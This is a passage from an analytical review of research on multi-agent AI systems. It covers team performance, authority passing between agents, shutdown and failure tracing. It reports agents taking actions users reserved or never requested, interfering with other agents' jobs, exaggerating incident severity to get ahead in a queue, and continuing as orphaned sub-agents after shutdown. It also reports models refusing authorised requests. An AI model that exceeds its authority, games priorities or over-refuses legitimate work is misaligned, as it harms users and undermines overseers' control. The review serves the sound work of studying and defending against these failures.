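The hub mostly made up for the performance lost by splitting the work. Centralised teams solved 46.3% of tasks, almost the same as a single agent, but took nearly four times as many turns. Independent teams, which have no hub, sometimes did better than a single agent. On web research, they did 22% worse with GPT-5.2, but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

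Teams with three working agents solved between 37% and 48% of tasks depending on how they were connected, which modestly supports the rival view that design matters more than the number of parts. But the study measures task performance rather than controllability. A person may be unable to interrupt a hub that catches a wrong figure, or may find it easy to shut down a team that often fails.

### More agents on the same task

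Other experiments hold the task fixed and vary the number of agents. In a smaller test with one to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier and centralised ones gained little beyond five. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that performance rises and then falls as the number of agents increases, while token use grows with the square of that number. The best size depends on the subject. In logic and abstract algebra, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, dropped by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight.

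Adding agents can increase a team's total output while making its work less orderly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20 and left the time limit unchanged. Most models completed more tasks in total, but pipeline efficiency, which suffers when agents are slow to process requests and submit finished work, fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Someone who looked only at output would miss this decline, though a supervisor following the work would have more open requests to track and more of them would be stuck.

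Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents. The teams built eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system, using a Kimi K2 model from the Chinese company Moonshot and the same roles and instructions at every size. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose after that, while total use kept climbing. They call eight the efficient size, but they did not measure how software quality changed as teams grew, so the result does not show whether 32 agents make more mistakes than eight. A team that uses few tokens per agent may be well organised, or its agents may be doing little.

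Adding even one more agent can reduce performance. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work".

Many studies that find teams perform better compare them with a single answer from one agent. Since a team makes more attempts, this comparison mixes the effect of teamwork with the effect of trying more often. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to separate the two. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that had a matched budget or could sample several answers. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage once the single agent could also sample several answers.

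On many of these tests, a firm could match or beat the accuracy of a multi-agent system by running one agent several times and taking a vote. There would be no messages between agents to supervise, so firms may not have to accept harder oversight to get better results. However, most of the tests measure reasoning, and voting is of little use for actions that cannot be repeated.

### More tools on the same task

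Kim and colleagues report a penalty for teams on tasks that involve many tools, which they attribute to coordination using up the budget that each agent needs to handle its tools. The evidence is weak. It rests on an interaction between the number of tools and efficiency (success divided by the relative number of turns), with a coefficient of −0.096 and p = 0.002, but p rises to 0.205 once the analysis allows for the similarity of results within a benchmark. The negative sign also doesn't fit well with a penalty for teams. Single agents are the most efficient systems, so a negative coefficient, taken by itself, means that their advantage shrinks as tools are added. On the office tasks, which had the most tools (16), teams ranged from 11% worse than a single agent to 6% better.

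The number of tools in that study also varied only between benchmarks, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between tasks such as office work and Minecraft. Experiments that change the tools but keep the task the same avoid this problem.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, with and without a single related tool that the questions did not require. The share of questions answered fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so misuse of the tool does not explain the drop. A firm that gives an agent a new tool may therefore change how the agent handles work that doesn't require the tool, and a log of tool calls would not show the change.

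A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, though some models then failed to use the tool when they needed it. A successful call earlier in the conversation helped less reliably. With one, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but lost 232 others.

Newer and stronger models seem to cope better with irrelevant tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, on problems in monitoring software, with access to system logs, a team chat and a project planner. Removing the chat and the planner made no significant difference to their success rates. Removing the logs as well cut success to 24% and 20% respectively. With 25 attempts per model in each set-up, the test could have missed a small effect, but a drop as large as Flash-Lite's would have been obvious.

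Experiments with larger collections of tools gave similar results. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 tasks for simulated applications, including messaging, shopping and share trading, and varied the number of irrelevant tools from none to the full set of more than 300 tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, performed markedly worse as tools were added, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, because near-duplicates displaced the right tool in the search results.

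ComplexMCP also counts unintended changes, a closer measure of control than success rate. For every 100 changes a task required, Gemini 3 Flash made about four unrequested ones, Claude Sonnet 4 made about eight, and human volunteers made fewer than one. Agents often assumed that they were starting from an empty state. For example, when asked to buy an item, an agent would add it to a basket that already held a banana from an earlier session and pay for both. Li and colleagues do not report whether such side effects become more common as irrelevant tools are added, which is the result most needed to test the claim about growth.

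Hiding tools, an obvious remedy, sharply reduced the agents' success rates. When the software showed the agent only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 55% to 13% and Claude Opus 4's from 42% to 11%. The selection left out tools for intermediate steps that the request did not mention, such as lifting a block on a contact before sending a message. Unintended changes also fell, probably because the agents got less done. A firm that restricts tools to keep control needs to know which ones the work depends on, and it cannot learn this from a similarity search.

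### How errors pass from agent to agent

Kim and colleagues classified failures by drawing on a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 paper by Mert Cemri and colleagues. The taxonomy has 14 failure types, on which annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The types fall into three groups: faulty specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Only misalignment requires more than one agent. A single agent can also receive a bad specification or skip a check, so a multi-agent system can fail for reasons unrelated to having several agents.

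*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) traces errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the problem, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak filled the roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations and tested them on 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school exams.

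The planner largely determined the outcome. GPT-4o as planner got 40% of the exam questions wrong, and Gemini 7%. The published repair rates for executors look very low: 1.3% for Gemini, 2.3% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. They appear to be percentages of all answers, including those that were already right, because calculated that way they match whole numbers of exam questions. If so, GPT-4o fixed about 8% of the faulty plans it received, Gemini about 14% and Claude about half.

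Claude's task was easier because most of the faulty plans it received came from GPT-4o, a weaker planner, whereas most of those GPT-4o received were its own. A model has difficulty detecting its own mistakes on a second reading, as one would expect if copies of a model tend to miss the same errors.

Critics corrected more answers than they spoiled, but the margin varied by model. GPT-4o corrected 5.2% of answers and spoiled 0.9%, while Claude corrected 3.0% and spoiled 1.9%. Whether a verifier agent is worth adding depends on which model fills the role, and a model's skill at the task itself is a poor predictor of its value as a verifier. Gemini was the best planner but changed the least as an executor or critic.

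### Structured handoffs

Barrak ran each chain in two versions. In the simple version, each agent passed its answer to the next. In the "accountable" version, a protocol validated each agent's output, passed it on in a fixed format and recorded it. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61% to 98%. On the logic questions, no combination of models gained more than about four points.

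Much of the 36-point gain probably came from the wording of the prompts rather than the handoff. The planner receives only the question, so Claude works alone at that stage. As planner, it answered 96% of the programming questions correctly, compared with 54% when Barrak tested it as a stand-alone model, so nearly all the improvement was present before any handoff. Three copies of GPT-4o finished with 89% on the same questions, which was also GPT-4o's score as planner.

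The exam questions provide better evidence for the structured chain. GPT-4o answered 60% of them correctly as planner, and a chain of three copies answered 77% correctly, so the later agents added about 17 points. However, the best chain, which used Gemini in every role, beat a single Gemini by only about one point. Structured chains also cost two to three times as much as single models and were roughly eight to ten times slower.

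Wu and colleagues also found a large difference between two ways of organising a team. In the team they designed, specialists report to a coordinator and speak to each other only when their parts of the program require it. This team completed 84% of the required functions in five web applications, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an established framework that also gives agents specialised roles. The new team made fewer calls to the model but used four times as many tokens, so it may have done better partly because it wrote more. In a comparison with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, the new team scored 86% to Claude Code's 82%, used about as many tokens and took longer.

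These results are consistent with the idea that structure helps, but the gains are largest where the comparison system was poorly organised, and they mostly bring a team up to the level of one good agent. Structure may still be worthwhile for whoever oversees the work, because a fixed format leaves a record that a person or program can inspect at each handoff.

### Shared mistakes and false consensus

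Adding agents that resemble each other brings less and less. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) had identical agents vote on seven tasks and found that the gain from each extra agent soon fell towards zero. A standard formula from statistics shows why. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents provide as much information as

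N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is ever worth more than two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating this from a small pilot, so that a firm can find out whether its team has reached such a ceiling before it pays for more agents.

Discussion among agents can make their answers less accurate. In one set of results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, covering 14 pairings of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A debate among five agents reached 71.5%, but a simple vote among the same agents before the debate reached 74.7%. The debate lowered the group's accuracy by about three points because some agents abandoned correct answers.

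Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the condition for this. Let a be the chance that a round of discussion turns a wrong agent right, and b the chance that it turns a right agent wrong. Discussion lowers average accuracy when it starts above a/(a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, the threshold is 67%, and a group that starts at 80% drops to 76% after one round. The derivation assumes that a and b don't depend on how many agents already agree, which is unlikely if agents tend to follow a majority. Even so, it explains why debate can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

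A supervisor who reads only the last round sees that the agents agree but misses the correct answers they abandoned along the way. Disagreement is a more useful signal than agreement. In the traces Kim and colleagues analysed, contradictory material made up 8.1% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. If agents are forced to agree before they report to a person, that person loses this warning.

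Mixing models is the usual proposal for avoiding shared mistakes, but weaker models also make more mistakes, and results so far are weak. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. In Barrak's chains, a Gemini planner, Claude executor and GPT-4o critic did no better than Gemini alone on any of the three question sets.

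Agents that run on different models can still rely on the same evidence, just as the agents in the refund example relied on one intake note. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same material and has no outside feedback, exchanging messages cannot add information about the right answer. The agents may still reason better by using more computation to work through that material.

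## Tests of how authority passes between agents

A team of agents can finish its task correctly and still take actions that nobody authorized. Success rates don't reveal this, so some researchers test for it directly by giving agents tools for actions the user has ruled out or reserved, and counting how often the agents use them.

### Five routes to the power to act

Computer systems control what a program may do by checking its credentials, such as a password or digital token, and looking up the permissions attached to them. An agent can gain the power to act by at least five routes. In the retailer's refund system, each route starts with something a person granted and leads to a power that nobody granted.

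| Route | What somebody granted | What nobody granted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own credentials | The IT department lets the payment agent issue refunds | This refund of $900 |
| A user's borrowed credentials | The clerk lets an agent log in as her to draft refunds | Everything else her login allows, such as editing customer records |
| A shared service account (a login for software) | The IT department sets up one login for all the refund agents | Each agent's use of permissions that only the others need |
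| Permissions inherited from an orchestrator | The head of refunds approves the orchestrator's access | The same access for every sub-agent it starts |
| A request to a better-placed agent | The IT department lets the payment agent issue refunds | The intake agent's power to set off a payment |

Permissions commonly extend beyond assigned work. Kanchi (2026) points out in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that firms grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but assign work by task, sometimes hour by hour. An agent responsible for one software release may therefore be able to cancel every job in the project. Human staff also have more permissions than they need, and mostly rely on custom to know what to leave alone.

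*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single agent. A user asks the agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some of them itself. Her login allows the agent to do this, although she didn't ask it to.

Adding agents widens the gap between the access agents have and the access their tasks require, even if nobody changes a permission. An agent that uses a shared login can do whatever the login allows, and a sub-agent that inherits its orchestrator's access can do everything the orchestrator can, however small its task.

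### The confused deputy

When one agent asks another with more permissions to act, the second can become a "confused deputy", the computer scientist Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program that uses its permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it has wrongly applied its own permissions instead of the employee's.

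To avoid this, the agent has to know who is asking and what that person may do. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions. Once a message reached the agent, the model could not distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in a document it had read.

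In a multi-agent system, the deputy may be several handoffs away from the person who made the request. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, suggest separating three questions: which agents can deliver a message, whose approval counts, and which agents can ask a tool to act. An agent that forwards a manager's approval of a $100 expense claim needs no right to approve claims, and the agent that receives the approval should not pay merely because the message arrived. The retailer's system does not separate these questions, so a note from the intake agent is enough to make the payment agent pay, even though the intake agent has no permission to pay.

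### When modest permissions combine

Suppose the retailer reorganises and gives three agents one permission each. The records agent may edit customer records. The approval agent may approve refunds of up to $200. The payment agent may pay any approved refund into the bank account on the customer's record. No agent can send money by itself.

The customer who returned the kettle mentions that she has changed banks, and the records agent enters the new account. The approval agent receives the mistaken figure of $900, which is above its limit, so it approves five refunds of $180 instead. The payment agent pays all five. The retailer has sent $900 to an account that no person has checked. Each agent stayed within its permission, but nobody at the retailer had decided that software could do this.

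*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, lists this among the ways in which controls on single components fail to control the whole. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Three permissions can form four combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. Most combinations are harmless, but nobody can review them one by one.

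Checking each sequence as a whole can catch many of the harmful ones. A running total for each order would have stopped the second $180. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could break a consent rule through steps that were each permitted, and the agent did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked how the steps combined prevented every violation, while one that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference.

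Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations escape any such guard. In their example, an assistant that arranges meetings may reveal when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why she is busy. Detecting a leak requires comparing two runs in which she is busy at the same hours but for different reasons. If the assistant offers different hours, the reason has influenced the offer. Either run alone is consistent with correct behavior, so a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must miss all leaks of this kind, whatever model it uses. Nine language models approved the individual actions almost every time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. A monitor that sees only one run can prevent these leaks if false alarms are acceptable, for example by blocking every reply once the assistant has read the private calendar.

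### Delegation with no attacker

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an attacker in *MasDrift*, whereas much research on agent security involves an attacker who plants false instructions. They wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, and recorded 90,000 runs with and without safeguards. Each task combines work the user wants done with actions the user has reserved, and the agents have the tools for both. For example, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but pay nothing until the user approves.

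The table gives averages over five models without safeguards. In the supervised arrangements, supervisors divide up the work and only the agents at the bottom use the tools.

| Arrangement | Agents using tools | Tasks with a reserved action taken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers who hand work to each other | 2 to 8 | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervisors | 2 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
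| Two levels | 4 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 8 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Eight peers took reserved actions in 0.6% of tasks, compared with 19.8% for eight workers under three levels of supervisors. Both groups had eight workers, so the number of workers cannot explain the difference. This supports the view that design matters more than the number of parts, although reserved actions did become more common when growth added levels of delegation. The deeper hierarchies also made more handoffs and had more chances to call tools, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth. A firm that chose peers to avoid unauthorised actions would also have a task completion rate about ten percentage points lower.

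Xu and colleagues argue that the user's restriction gets lost as supervisors restate the task, usually at the first handoff. Their figures only partly support this. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and three levels, the agents took reserved actions in 23% of tasks, but the model that judged the traces found the restriction weakened or missing in only 1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the restriction was weakened or missing in about half of the tasks, but the agents took reserved actions in only 1%. In the Gemini runs, either the judge overlooked many losses or agents often received the restriction and acted anyway, in which case more faithful handoffs would not be enough to prevent reserved actions.

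Firms can save money by having a strong model direct cheaper ones, so Xu and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GPT-5.4 Nano workers. This mixed team took reserved actions more often than teams of either model alone, which testing each model separately would not have predicted. Averaged over the supervised arrangements, it did so in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and about 9% for all-Nano teams.

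Agents may also interfere with another agent's work. Kanchi placed two agents in a shared system for releasing software, where each could cancel the other's jobs but was told to manage only its own. Neither agent interfered when the system did not list this as a suggested action, although the tool was available. When the agents were competing and the system listed the action and stated its benefit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18.

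Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs across this system and a second one. Their explanations were usually that interfering would harm the other agent or be unfair, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was. An agent that holds back only to avoid harm may still exceed its authority when it sees no harm in doing so.

Zhang and colleagues find that agents exceed their authority even in harmless cases. They ran 286 tasks with four models in 24 configurations, and agents acted outside the user's request in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action was directly harmful and 20.8% when it was not. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they did not. They were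 not assigned to consult or not, so the lower rate may be because more cautious agents asked more often.

### Requests that claim authority

The tests above measure whether agents stay within a request. Other experiments measure whether agents check that the person or agent behind a request had the right to make it.

Siu and colleagues wrote 135 pairs of scenarios, each pair containing the same request, authorised in one scenario but not in the other. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, first saw the requests without any information about authority. They carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. They handled both correctly in 5.8% of pairs, but only by luck, because the two scenarios looked identical to them.

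The researchers then added two facts that a computer system can supply: who wrote each document and which actions the session permits. The models now handled 49% of pairs correctly. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still completed only about 63% of authorised ones. Some models refused because the data seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it.

Zhu and colleagues tested requests that came with invalid approvals. Nemotron 3 Super attempted the requested action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. A short program in the tool checked the approvals and blocked every attempt. Because the program rejects all invalid approvals, this result was certain in advance, but it shows how little the outcome needs to depend on the model's judgement.

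Doubts about a claim of authority can also be lost when one agent summarises information for another. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied models that approve or block actions after reading another agent's summary. When the summary kept the claim that somebody had authorised the action but omitted that nobody had verified this claim, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Both are small, older models, but approval rates shifted by similar amounts for two commercially hosted models.

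Approval from another agent can make a model more or less compliant. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested small models from four companies on harmful tasks. Telling the model that a planning agent had approved the task raised compliance for two, made little difference for the third and lowered it for the fourth. In a follow-up test, compliance fell sharply when a model was told to evaluate the task independently. Hu found such instructions less dependable, because some models still accepted unverified claims and others began to reject legitimate requests.

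*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that, across 19 simulated situations, agents with more trust in each other complete more tasks but also share more information than the task requires.

### An identity for every agent

A firm can fix shared and borrowed logins straightforwardly by giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, tied to a named owner. This mostly adds administrative work, since somebody must issue, track and withdraw an identity for each copy, including sub-agents that run for only a few seconds.

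Verifying an agent's identity does not establish that its action is permitted. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of four agents on 60 tasks, with a reviewing agent whose approvals were not genuine. Signatures alone stopped none of the unsafe actions when the attacker held the key for signing approvals. A separate program that compared each action with a written policy stopped all of them. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the policy, so the test shows that the program enforced the policy it was given, but it does not show that a firm would write the right policy.

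For large payments, a firm can require several approvals. Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of such a rule by the smallest number of approvers who would have to be compromised to produce a valid approval of a false claim. If any two of three managers must sign, the number is two, but it may fall to one if the managers share a login. A valid approval can still be mistaken, because the signatures do not prove that the customer is owed the money.

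### Narrowing permissions or returning to the request

A second remedy narrows permissions at each delegation, so that a sub-agent never has more than its task needs. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of a programming team in which one agent may write only to the login code, another may only run tests, and a third may delete only temporary files. The retailer could limit the payment agent to one payment, for one order, up to the price of the returned item.

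Limits can also be so tight that they get in the way of legitimate work, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that make payments, warns. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by letting agents narrow a list of permissions at each handoff. No reserved action went through, but the narrowing blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the tasks required, and in the worst case the share of completed tasks fell by 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents could not foresee what later agents would need. Since language models chose the limits, the result does not apply to narrow permissions that a person designs for a stable process.

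Xu and colleagues also tried authorising each action afresh. A separate agent read the user's original request and wrote a rule for every tool. The system then checked each call against these rules and ignored what the agents had told each other. This reduced reserved actions for every model configuration, blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points on average. It used 6.6% to 19.3% more tokens, compared with 16.2% to 42.0% more for narrowing at each handoff. Some reserved actions still went through, partly because the main test automatically approved every action that the check referred to the user. In practice a person would have to decide on those actions, which adds work for reviewers who are already short of time.

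The check also needs a reliable copy of the original request. Some authorisation software treats the latest user message as the request. But in long runs, agents such as Claude Code and Codex replace old messages with a summary to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that all 1,108 automatic summaries it recorded appeared where such software looks for the user's message. A summary can contain text from outsiders, so the software could treat an outsider's instruction as the user's. Storing the original request outside the conversation would avoid this.

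Kanchi compared two kinds of check in a simulated queue of security incidents, where each agent was responsible for one incident. Without a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15. A fixed program that consulted the list of assignments reduced both figures to zero with almost no overhead. A language model used as the check also stopped all interference, but needed 10 to 30 extra calls per run, each taking about 0.8 seconds. Neither check stopped agents from exaggerating the severity of their own incidents to get ahead in the queue, because each agent was allowed to set that severity. For the same reason, an agent allowed to pay up to $200 can still pay $180 when it should have paid $90.

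Outside checks cannot correct excessive caution. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every unauthorised action would raise the share of pairs handled correctly only from 49% to 63%, because the models would still fail to carry out many authorised requests.

### Withdrawing authority in mid-task

A permission may be valid when a task begins but lapse before an agent uses it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested such cases. In 72 of 90 multi-agent runs, the system made a change after its authority to do so had ended, although all 90 runs looked successful. Checking shortly before the change leaves a gap in which the authority can still lapse. In a separate comparison, systems without a check made twelve unauthorised changes, systems that rechecked the resource made nine, and systems that combined the check and the change in one indivisible step made none.

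Many digital tokens expire after a fixed time, which suits people better than it suits fast software. An agent that takes ten actions a second can take 600 in the last minute before its token expires, even if its owner has already withdrawn the authority. A token that allows only 20 actions limits unauthorised actions to 20, however fast the agent works. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an analysis in which limiting tokens by number of actions reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. The agent must renew an action-limited token more often, and if the renewal service fails, legitimate work stops too.

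Withdrawing an agent's authority is different from shutting it down. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that different parties may hold these powers, for example when a software vendor runs an agent for a customer. The customer can end the agent's right to act on its behalf, but only the vendor can shut the agent down. Dias Ferreira argues that every agent should have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down.

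If the head of refunds notices the $900 and stops the orchestrator, the payment agent may already have its instructions and its own credentials, so it can keep working as an orphaned sub-agent after the orchestrator has stopped. A recursive shutdown would also stop every agent below the orchestrator. To do this, the system must keep a register of which agent started which and prevent any agent from starting another outside it. The system also needs a way to clean up half-finished work, such as a refund that an agent has approved but not yet paid.

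Recursive shutdown lacks comparable experimental evidence. In their experiments, Kanchi, Xu and colleagues, and Siu and colleagues measured whether agents took an action, but none stopped an orchestrator to see whether its sub-agents also stopped.

### An old problem with known solutions?

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), whose employer sells security software for agents, write in *Delegation Without Trust* that distributed computing has long faced the question of who may do what, and on whose authority. Firms have assigned permissions by role since the 1990s. OAuth, which gives an application limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect, which handles logins, are mature standards. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are credentials whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The principle that a system should check every access is older than all of these.

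The tests give this objection considerable support. Whenever a fixed program outside the model had a clear rule to enforce, it enforced the rule, even when the agents had been careless or misled. A firm can use existing tools to give each refund agent a separate login, a payment limit and a running total, whether it has three agents or thirty.

Tallam replies that the older methods assume that people make the requests, resources stay the same, and systems have clear boundaries. Agents fit these assumptions poorly for two reasons. First, users give instructions in ordinary language. "Sort out the kettle refund" does not say whether the agent may change the customer's bank details, and a table of permissions cannot settle what the user meant. Second, an orchestrator can create sub-agents during a task, so an administrator cannot list them beforehand and decide what each may do. *DelegateGuard*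 (2026) adds that the older techniques each address part of the problem, while delegated work needs them together.

Standards for agents are still at an early stage. Tallam describes two main efforts as of May 2026: a proposed extension of OpenID Connect that would record chains of delegation, and a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, for tokens that record and narrow authority at each handoff. Early software for these tokens verified one in about 0.05 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. These results are good evidence that the tokens work, but they do not show that agents will narrow permissions sensibly. The US standards agency NIST has also begun an initiative on agent standards. Reid and colleagues still count agent identity standards among the gaps. This gap matters most between firms, because the retailer cannot just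 issue a login to the supplier's agent.

The reply therefore applies more strongly to deciding what a user has authorised than to enforcing it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a language model still had to turn the user's request into rules, and it separated reserved from required actions with 97.7% to 99.2% accuracy. Those requests stated their limits explicitly, but real users often don't, and the retailer then has to either risk using a wrong rule or ask the clerk another question.

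## Tests of tracing a failure to its source

If every agent in the refund system has its own login, the logins show the retailer that the payment agent sent the $900, but not that it relied on a faulty note from the intake agent. Finding that out requires causal attribution. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well language models and human experts can do this from the logs of failed runs.

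### The decisive error

Most of these studies look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, correct the action at step i, and let the agents carry on from there. If τ(i) is the resulting run, the decisive error is at step

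i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }

and the decisive agent is the one that acted at that step. In the refund example, a short trace might look like this:

1. The orchestrator asks the intake agent to summarise the customer's email and order.
2. The intake agent writes that the customer returned an item, that the order value was $900 and that she bought it twelve days ago.
3. The policy agent replies that the return is eligible.
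4. The payment agent pays $900.
5. The orchestrator reports that the refund is complete.

The failure appears at step 4, when the payment agent sends the money. But if the intake agent had included the kettle's $90 price at step 2, the payment agent would have had the right amount. The payment agent could also have corrected the error at step 4, for example by opening the original order, but the formula selects step 2 because it came earlier.

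Step 1 is harder to classify. The refund would have been right if the orchestrator had asked for the price of the returned item. Whether its vague request was an error depends on what an orchestrator is expected to do, which the formula does not specify.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the source of a failure differently, as the earliest step at which the failure became inevitable, and takes each agent's role into account. Suppose the retailer had a reviewing agent whose job was to compare refunds with orders, and it let the $900 through. This definition would select the reviewer's step, because the system could have recovered until then. The formula would still select the intake agent's note. Scores from benchmarks with different definitions therefore don't measure quite the same skill.

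### How often the methods find it

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Of these logs, 58 come from hand-designed systems such as Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialised agents. The other 126 come from teams that software assembled.

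The researchers used a language model to find the error by giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, or repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the error. Giving it the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while going step by step worked best for identifying the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. Liao and colleagues put the accuracy of randomly guessing the step at 4.2% in the hand-designed logs and 19.1% in the automatic ones, which are much shorter.

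Newer methods follow information through the run. Liao and colleagues start where the failure becomes visible and trace back to the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidate steps, and they use a language model to judge whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

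*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether agents correctly used what they received. In one example, a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps how steps depend on each other and estimates how much each correction would improve the outcome.

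| Who&When logs | Method | Model | Correct answer supplied | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Hand-designed | Guo and colleagues | Jev | No | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Hand-designed | *DCFA* | GPT-5 | Yes | not measured | 24.1% |
| Automatic | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Automatic | Guo and colleagues | Jev | No | 66.7% | 54.0% |
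| Automatic | *DCFA* | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | not measured | 53.2% |

The figures from Liao and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues are comparable in that both methods worked on the same logs without the correct answers, although the models differ. On the hand-designed logs, their step accuracy differs by about one log out of 58. The *DCFA* figures are less comparable because that method received the correct answer to each task. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, having the correct answers raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%.

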